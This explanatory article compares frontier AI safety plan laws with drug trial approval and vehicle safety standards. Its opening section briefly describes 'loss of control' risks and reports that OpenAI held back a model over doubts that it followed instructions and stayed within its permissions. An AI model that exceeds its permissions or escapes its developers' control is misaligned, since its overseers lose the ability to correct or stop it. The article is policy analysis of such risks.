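# Safety plan requirements for frontier AI developers, compared with drug trials and vehicle safety standards

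## What is an AI safety plan, and why is it compared with seat belts and drug trials?

An AI safety plan is a company's written account of how it will find and reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from the AI models it builds. Developers began publishing these plans voluntarily in 2023, and California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring them from the largest developers. Other names for the plans include safety framework, frontier AI framework, and safety and security protocol.

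The plans cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract and debugging a program. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The developer is the company that trains the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers (parameters) until the output is useful. Few companies can afford to do this at the frontier. TeamDay's *Alex Bores*, an undated profile of the New York legislator who wrote that state's law, lists the developers covered by the law as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta.

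Legislators have mostly decided which AI models to regulate by the amount of computation used to train them. California's threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text the model learns from, so a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion fragments. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. It is less clear how well the threshold measures danger, and that question contributed to the failure of California's first bill.

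AI safety plans address harms that are rare but very large. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage. One worry is that a model might give someone with modest training enough help to make and spread a pathogen as a weapon. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". Gounardes (2025) used this remark in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* to press for New York's bill. Another worry is that a model could carry out cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

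Loss of control, the hardest of these harms to picture, means that a model does things its developer and users did not ask for and cannot easily stop. Small versions of this already appear in testing. In autumn 2026, OpenAI held back its newest model because of doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

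The plans mostly leave out everyday harms. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member, said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* that his AI safety bill was one of many, with others from him and his colleagues covering deepfakes, data transparency and the workforce. He focused this one on catastrophic harm because he thought almost nobody else in government was dealing with it.

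### What a plan commits a company to do

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early and much-copied safety plan. It sorted models into levels modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model could reach the third level by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. This is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that is defined in advance and triggers stronger precautions.

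Anthropic promised to run tests, called evaluations, for the threshold every time the effective computation behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model crossed the threshold, the company had to tighten its security so that criminals could not easily steal the model. It also could not release the model if expert testers, trying hard to get dangerous help from it, found any meaningful risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic had to pause training until they were.

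Under this policy, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with third-level safeguards in May 2025. The company applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, at least for help with weapons such as biological ones. It had not established that the model had done so.

But Anthropic wrote the threshold, designed the tests, judged the results and could revise the policy, and nobody outside the company could force it to do any of this.

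### From company policy to law

In July 2023 seven companies made the first promises, which were looser than Anthropic's. They told the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Before its international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. It graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk and barred the release of any model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published its plan in May 2024.

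Later that month, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the West signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a plan before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that stated the level of risk it would find intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. However, the companies set their own levels and would face no penalty for breaking the commitments.

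California's legislature tried to make safety plans legally enforceable with Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, although all three had promised in Seoul to write similar plans.

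Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a rule aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Bores told Tech Brew that the lesson he took from their report was that governments have limited time to shape the technology before industry habits become too fixed to change. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which still requires developers to write, publish and follow a plan.

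New York developed its version, the RAISE Act, over the same period. Bores sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and a second in December, took their corrections both times, and kept amending the bill until it passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, with agreement on further changes.

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet them, and a safety plan is part of it. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers signed the code. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, took this as proof that New York's bill was feasible too. That is a fair point against anyone who called the bill unworkable, but companies' willingness to sign doesn't establish that the plans make anyone safer.

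### Four ways to regulate a dangerous product

Governments had several older methods to choose from when they turned to regulating AI, and the comparisons with cars and drugs come from two of them.

Under pre-market approval, the strictest approach, a company may not sell its product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it and approved it. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* calls this "approval regulation" and defines it as requiring a minimum of experiments on the product and a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. New medicines are the usual example. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve them.

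Under a performance standard, the government sets a required result and a test for it, and leaves the design to the manufacturer. A rule for cars, for example, might limit the force on a crash-test dummy's chest when the car hits a wall at a given speed. This approach works only if someone knows what to measure. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no official approves a new model before it goes on sale, but the regulator can buy one, crash it, and order a recall if it fails.

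Management-based regulation requires each company to analyse its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, and follow it. It suits cases where hazards differ from firm to firm, or where the firm understands them better than the regulator does. American seafood processors have worked under this kind of regulation since 1997. A processor identifies the points in its production where, for example, bacteria could grow, sets limits on temperature or time at those points, and keeps records for government inspectors.

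Another method is liability after harm, where nobody checks anything in advance. An injured person sues, a court may order the company to pay, and that prospect is supposed to keep the company careful. The method is much weaker when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or when no one can trace the cause. Both could be true of an epidemic that somebody started with a model's help.

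A safety plan law is management-based regulation. Bores has described his own bill this way: "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it." He meant that the burden was light, but critics who want stricter rules could use the same sentence as a complaint, because a regulator may be able to punish a company for departing from its plan but have no power to tell it that the plan is too weak.

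Actual legislation mixes these methods. SB 1047 would have allowed lawsuits, which are a form of liability. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, went well beyond requiring a plan. It would have prohibited the release of models that carried a catastrophic risk, Tech Brew reported.

### Who draws the comparisons, and to what end

Bores is the politician most closely associated with the seat belt comparison. "Putting a seat belt on the Lamborghini doesn't really slow down the Lamborghini," he said, adding that it saves many lives. TeamDay quotes the remark without saying where or when he made it. He seems to be answering a standard argument against bills like his RAISE Act, that they slow the industry down. Venture capital firms and technology groups lobbied against the act, and Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund with money from investors and AI companies, chose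 Bores's campaign for Congress as its first target.

Bores also argues that some of the biggest advances in AI came from people working on safety. His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its steps before it answers. The first example is good, since safety researchers did much of the early work. The second is weaker, because the best-known early paper, which came from Google in 2022, was about getting better scores on arithmetic and reasoning problems. Even two good examples would show only that safety research can pay for itself, not what it costs a company to hold back a finished model for testing.

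Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has also used a car as a comparison. Speaking by video link to a conference in Geneva, he complained that huge amounts are being invested in persuading the public that regulating AI slows progress, Black Belt News Network (2026) reported. He described a speeding car with no steering wheel. A seat belt protects people in a crash, while a steering wheel lets the driver avoid one, so Hinton was making a point about control that is missing from the Lamborghini comparison.

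The drug comparison is older than any of the safety plan laws. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses named the FDA as a model for a new AI agency. One witness, OpenAI chief Sam Altman, asked for rules that would encourage safety. Another, the researcher Gary Marcus, wanted an FDA-like body to weigh risks and benefits before a company deployed a model on a large scale. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* called the idea terrible, arguing that licensing would slow innovation and barely reduce the risks.

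Three years later a White House official made the comparison. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying a possible executive order on new models. Those that might create vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). He was talking specifically about the danger that models like Anthropic's Mythos posed to business and government computer networks.

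Hinton went further on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026, calling for an FDA-style approval system, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). He argued that nobody can invent a drug and put it on the market without first convincing the FDA, which takes a lot of work and about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that much. He considered AI too useful in science and medicine to stop its development. The same idea had come up at a recent closed briefing for US senators, which left him a little more hopeful, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), though he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried. He also guessed that there might be only a year or two left before matters became much worse, but said this was speculation.

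People use the seat belt comparison to argue that safety costs little, and the drug trial comparison to argue that proof should come before release. But a drug trial takes a billion dollars and a long wait, while a seat belt is cheap and doesn't slow the car. Hinton mentions the expense of trials himself and doesn't treat it as an objection. A supporter of safety plans who uses both comparisons should explain how much expense and delay they have in mind.

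Neither comparison closely fits the central duty in Bores's law. Seat belts are subject to performance standards, and drug trials are part of pre-market approval, but a developer can meet this duty without passing a test set by the government or getting a regulator's permission to release the model.

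## How do drug trials establish that a medicine is safe enough to sell?

The FDA's power over new medicines comes from the *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code, which puts the burden of proof on the company. The company's application must include full reports of the studies on whether the drug is safe and works. Congress created this system in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a medicine had killed or maimed people.

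### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had for some time prescribed safely as a tablet and a powder to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). More than 100 people died after taking it, many of them children with sore throats.

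Massengill had broken no law by selling an untested drug, or even a poisonous one. The FDA could seize the stock only for misbranding, because the name "Elixir Sulfanilamide" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't. FDA inspectors helped recover about 234 of the 240 gallons, but they would have had no legal power to do so if Massengill had called the product a "solution". A few simple animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have exposed the danger.

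A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. Congress passed it after the deaths, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938 as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but if the agency did not act within 60 days, they could start selling the drug.

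In 1960, the American company Merrell applied to the FDA under these rules to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, one of the seven full-time and four part-time staff who reviewed all new drugs. At the end of the 60 days, she asked for better evidence. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) explains that Merrell had not proved the drug was safe, though Kelsey did not necessarily think it was unsafe. Merrell kept sending more material, which Kelsey found inadequate each time. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, according to the FDA.

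Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Kelsey kept it off the American market, but Merrell had already distributed it to about 1,200 doctors there. Some 20,000 patients took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that 17 babies in the United States had deformities.

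Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which ended the 60-day default. The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, and had 180 days to decide. Trial volunteers had to give informed consent. Companies had to report serious side effects after sale and prove that a drug worked, using adequate and well-controlled studies. The proof-of-effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety, and it became the main target of the law's critics.

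### From animal tests to the label

A company first tests a candidate drug on animals. It then asks the FDA for permission to try the drug on people, and submits the animal results, details of manufacture and a plan for the trials. The agency has 30 days to respond. It can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, but it rarely does. Trials on people then usually run in three phases, with these typical figures from the FDA's *Step 3*:

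| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and further side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find less common side effects | About 25% to 30% |

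Multiplying the shares gives a success rate of 6% to 7% for drugs that enter human trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found a similar rate of 7.9% for 2011 to 2020.

Before each trial, the company writes a protocol specifying who may take part, how many people the trial needs, what dose they will receive and how researchers will analyse the results. The protocol also names the primary endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, such as survival time. The company has to choose it in advance because luck can make a useless drug look good on some measure. Suppose a company measured 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of looking favourable by luck. The chance of at least one favourable result would be about 40%, and a company that could choose its endpoint afterwards would choose that one.

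Many patients get better without treatment, so a trial also needs a comparison group. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. They try to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which. If people often guess correctly, the trial may not count as evidence. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, gives the example of a test of how far patients can walk in six minutes, where patients who know they are on the drug might try harder.

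The company designs and pays for the trials. It can ask the FDA for advice and then ignore it, since the agency allows "wide latitude in clinical trial design" within federal standards. But the FDA decides whether the company's evidence is good enough.

When the trials are finished, the company must give the FDA all its studies and data, including disappointing results. A team of specialists then has six to ten months to reach a decision, according to FDA's *Step 4*. Doctors and statisticians check the clinical results, pharmacologists check the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for signs of fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The FDA has reported 300 to 400 such inspections a year, about 3% of which lead to its most serious classification. Inspectors also visit the factory. The company has to show that it will sell the same product it tested, which would be awkward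 for AI developers, who often change a model after release.

No drug is completely safe, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks in the use described on the label. Side effects that make patients violently ill can be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. The agency therefore reviews the label with the company as part of the approval, including its directions for use and list of side effects. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends the company a letter describing the problems, and the company can run more studies, ask for a hearing or give up.

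### How strong the proof has to be

By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing so well. For decades the FDA generally wanted two successful trials, which reduced a useless drug's chance of passing to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

The share of useless drugs among those that pass a single trial depends on how many useless drugs enter, and it can be much higher than the 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes. Suppose that 1,000 drugs enter, 100 of them work, and 90% of the working drugs pass. Then 90 working drugs pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. After a second trial, 81 working drugs remain and probably at most one useless drug.

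In February 2026 two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would normally ask for one trial plus other confirming evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argued that scientists now understand how drugs act in the body well enough to have other grounds for confidence. They added that a single large trial may cost $30 million to $150 million. In terms of the example, they were assuming that fewer useless drugs now reach the final stage. But by the FDA's own figures, most drugs that enter Phase 3 never reach the market, so weak candidates must still be fairly common.

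The change is smaller than it sounds. Since 1997, Congress has allowed approvals based on one trial plus confirming evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 approvals had more often rested on one study than on any other number. Both officials have since left their posts, but the FDA issued draft guidance in the same direction in June. In September, the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

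### Harms that a trial is too small to find

Even two excellent trials can miss a rare side effect. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

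(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication from a procedure. It works for groups of more than about 30 patients.

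If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, the trial results would be consistent with 1,000 cases of liver failure. With only 300 trial patients and no cases, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients. Evidence on long-term use can come from even fewer patients. An international guideline that the FDA publishes accepts 100 patients treated for a full year, and if none of them has liver failure, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

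Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling for arthritis in 1999, exposed a related weakness. About 5,000 patients had taken it in the trials supporting Merck's application for approval, and FDA reviewers saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes. In 2000 Merck published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Vioxx stayed on sale after the FDA added the finding to its label in 2002.

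Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Researchers found about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on Vioxx, against 0.8 on a placebo. By then about 20 million Americans had taken the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

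An extra risk of roughly 1 in 140 a year isn't rare by the standard of the rule of three, but that rule applies to harms that nobody in the trial suffers. Older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a few more don't stand out unless the comparison group is large. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 3,100 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling that adds this much risk. That explains why the original application contained no warning, though it doesn't excuse the four years that passed after the trial in 2000.

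The FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approval because use by millions of patients can reveal side effects that a trial is too small to detect. Companies must forward reports of serious side effects to the agency, and doctors and patients can submit their own. These reports work well for detecting an unusual illness, but much less well for detecting extra cases of a common one. Partly because of Vioxx, Congress gave the agency the power in 2007 to order further studies and label changes.

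### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

All this is slow and expensive. Prasad and Makary put the average time to bring a drug to market at well over seven years, and the industry group estimates 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) estimated the median research cost of a new drug at about $1 billion, which matches the figure Hinton used. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016), using companies' confidential data, estimated $2.6 billion. Both estimates include the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

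Delay also harms patients. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, then a year of extra testing leads to 1,000 more deaths, unless the testing prevents a comparable harm. Critics add that the FDA has a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug appear in newspapers and before congressional committees, while people who die waiting for a good one usually never know that it existed.

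The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the growth of the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 amendments. The actual number had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, far below his prediction. He found little evidence that the amendments had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, and concluded that patients had lost about as much as they would from a tax of 5% to 10% on their medicines.

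William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain around the same time and found that many more new drugs had reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". He estimated that one of these medicines, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975 because it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. Other drugs of the same type turned out to save many lives, so the episode supports both the case for caution and the case for faster approval.

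Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries without the new law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) tested this by comparing research productivity, the number of new drugs for a given amount of spending, in Britain and the United States. During the 1960s productivity fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. This suggests that American regulation caused a good part of the American decline, but not all of it.

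Peltzman's other claim, that few ineffective drugs had been on sale, has held up less well. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to review whether the drugs it had approved since 1938, based only on evidence of safety, actually worked. By 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Patients had been spending money on these products, and some had presumably gone without better treatments.

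The best evidence on delay comes from a later reform. Before 1992 the FDA took an average of 21 to 29 months to decide on an application, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). Congress then let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs the agency approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe. However, Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later.

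Philipson's result is a strong argument for hiring enough reviewers but a much weaker one for asking companies for less proof, because the fees shortened the wait after the trials without changing the standard of proof.

How much evidence to require before approving a drug also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, they calculated that the FDA should tolerate a false-positive rate of roughly 25%, instead of the usual 2.5%. Few people would accept that rate for a drug that healthy people take to prevent a mild illness.

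### Approval first, confirmation later

Since 1992 the FDA has used accelerated approval to get some drugs for serious diseases to patients sooner. The company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For an HIV drug, this might be the amount of virus in the blood, which changes long before a trial could show whether the drug prevents deaths. The company must keep studying the drug after approval, and the FDA can withdraw it if those studies don't show the benefit.

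Most early HIV drugs reached patients this way. So did Gleevec, a leukaemia treatment that the FDA approved in 2001 after Phase 2 trials, based on its effect on cancer cells in the blood and bone marrow. Prasad and Makary note that the later fall in deaths is visible in national cancer statistics.

Gleevec is an unusually good case. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed up 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs after more than five years and found that confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit in only 20. Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the agency's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on sale until 2023. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a confirmatory trial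 to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

That power doesn't cover every drug approved on a surrogate endpoint. Over the past two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. A regular approval doesn't automatically require a confirmatory trial.

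## How do vehicle safety standards work, and what did seat belts achieve?

For the first half of the twentieth century, Americans blamed road deaths mainly on bad drivers and bad roads. Carmakers decided for themselves how well a car would protect its occupants until 1966, when Congress gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards for new vehicles. New cars soon had to have seat belts, but most people didn't wear them until their states required it.

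### From the driver to the car

In the early 1950s researchers at Cornell University began collecting police and medical reports on what injured people in crashes. The reports showed that being ejected from the car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, although many motorists believed they would be safer if they were thrown clear. Pilots had used seat belts for decades, and the American Medical Association urged carmakers to consider fitting them.

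Ford offered seat belts and a padded dashboard as options on its 1956 cars, made stronger door latches standard, and spent a third of its advertising budget on safety. General Motors (GM) opposed the idea. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, describes how an industry committee chaired by GM's safety engineer concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that recommending them would be unethical. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never published it.

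Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and by late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. The industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. Henry Ford II reportedly complained about the head of his Ford division, Robert McNamara: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Arbel (2026) repeats the remark in *Catalytic Regulation*, an essay on how governments could reward AI companies for safety work.

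The sales figures don't support the industry's conclusion. Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4% in a year when industry sales fell by about a quarter. Ronan also reports that Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers who had been making about 50 a month. The belts cost Ford about $5 each to supply. Although they were a popular option, only 11% to 14% of Ford's buyers ordered them.

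Volvo went further in 1959, when it made the three-point belt standard and let competitors use it. Its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed the belt as a single strap across the lap and chest that people could fasten with one hand. Arbel treats Volvo's decision as proof that a company can do well by leading on safety, and Volvo's reputation supports that. But American law did not require belts of any kind in new cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal, so Volvo's example was slow to protect people who bought other cars.

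In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style ahead of safety and attacked GM's Chevrolet Corvair in particular. He argued that because drivers make mistakes, cars should be built to protect people when they do, as a "second line of defense".

GM's response did more for his cause than the book had. The company paid private detectives to look into his politics, friends and sex life, and they followed him into a Senate office building. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts how GM's president apologised at a televised hearing in March 1966. The Senate passed a vehicle safety bill 76 to 0 in June, the House passed its version 317 to 0 in August, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September. The drug laws had followed sudden disasters, but cars were killing about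 50,000 Americans every year, and Congress passed a law only after a scandal over one company's behaviour.

### Standards, self-certification and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now enforces the Act. Its standards must be practicable, meet a need for safety, and be "stated in objective terms". In the main frontal crash test, for instance, a car carrying belted, instrumented dummies hits a rigid wall at up to 35 miles per hour. The chest of the dummy representing an average man must not compress by more than 63 millimetres, and a score calculated from the acceleration of its head must not exceed 700. The standard also requires belts and air bags, but the manufacturer decides how they, the seats and the body of the car work together to meet those limits.

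Writing an objective test can be difficult. In 1972 a federal appeals court delayed a standard for automatic crash protection because NHTSA had described the test dummy too loosely. Two dummies could both fit the description and give different results, so a carmaker could not know in advance whether its car would pass.

Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA checks them after they go on sale. It buys a sample of new models from dealers and pays laboratories to test them. If a model fails, the manufacturer has to recall it and fix the problem free of charge.

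A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, because the standards cover only the hazards that somebody thought to write a test for. The law therefore also requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars at its own expense. The agency looks for patterns in complaints and crash reports, and can open an investigation and order a recall. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before the agency orders one.

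This depends on companies being honest and on the agency noticing when they aren't. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. Some GM employees had known about the fault for more than a decade, and NHTSA staff had twice decided against opening a formal investigation. A compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

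European countries use type approval instead. A manufacturer submits a new model to a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and an approved laboratory carries out or witnesses the tests. The authority then issues a certificate valid across the European Union, and the manufacturer declares that each car it builds matches the approved type. The authority also checks that the factory can keep producing cars like the one it approved.

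Approval in advance can also fail, as it did with Volkswagen. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Both European and American authorities had approved the cars, because the United States requires advance approval for emissions, though not for crash safety. Researchers discovered the higher emissions in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the open road. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and order recalls, which brings the European system closer to the American one.

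Neither the American nor the European approach is clearly safer. In 2015, researchers in Michigan and Sweden compared crashes on both continents and found that cars built to European rules protected people better in frontal and side crashes, while cars built to American rules did better in rollovers.

### Getting people to buckle up

The first federal belt standard took effect in 1968. It didn't require Volvo's design, and many carmakers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts, AAA Northeast notes. Few people wore seat belts. Marist Poll puts use at 11% to 14% in the early 1970s.

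NHTSA's first response was to require carmakers, from the 1974 model year, to fit either automatic crash protection or an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Nearly all chose the interlock. The car would start only if the driver sat down before fastening the belt, and a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep it from starting. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) found that NHTSA had introduced the system without extensive study or pilot testing.

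More people did wear belts in cars with interlocks. But drivers hated the interlocks, and in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring either them or warning buzzers that lasted longer than eight seconds. Carmakers replaced the interlocks with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds, for which the National Academies could find no empirical justification. Congress did not lift the ban on longer warnings until 2012, so one badly received rule had kept the agency from requiring a useful and much milder measure for 38 years.

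The Department of Transportation next tried to protect people without requiring them to do anything. In 1977 it ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", meaning air bags or belts that closed around a person automatically. NHTSA cancelled the order in 1981, under President Ronald Reagan. It reasoned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost every car, that owners could easily detach them, and that the rule might therefore achieve very little at considerable cost.

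The insurance company State Farm and others sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The court held that an agency may change its policy but has to give a reasoned explanation based on the evidence. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring air bags, which it hadn't done. By five votes to four, the court also found that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Unlike an ordinary belt, which a person has to remember to fasten on every trip, an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it.

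The department restored the requirement in 1984, but carmakers would not have to fit passive restraints if states containing two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring people to wear seat belts by April 1989. That gave the industry a strong reason to lobby for such laws. According to ABC 17 News, New York passed the first in 1984, and it covered only the front seats. Dozens of states followed, but too few of their laws met the federal conditions, so the country got both belt laws and passive restraints. Congress later made front air bags compulsory.

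The laws worked much faster than the equipment had:

| | 1983 | 1987 | 1994 | 2000 | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-seat belt use | 14% | 42% | 58% | 71% | 86% | 91% |

The first two figures come from observers in 19 cities and the rest from national surveys, so the early ones are less reliable. The latest is from NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). It also reports that belt use is 91.9% in the 35 states (plus Washington, DC) where police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 88.7% in the other states, including New Hampshire, which has no belt law for adults.

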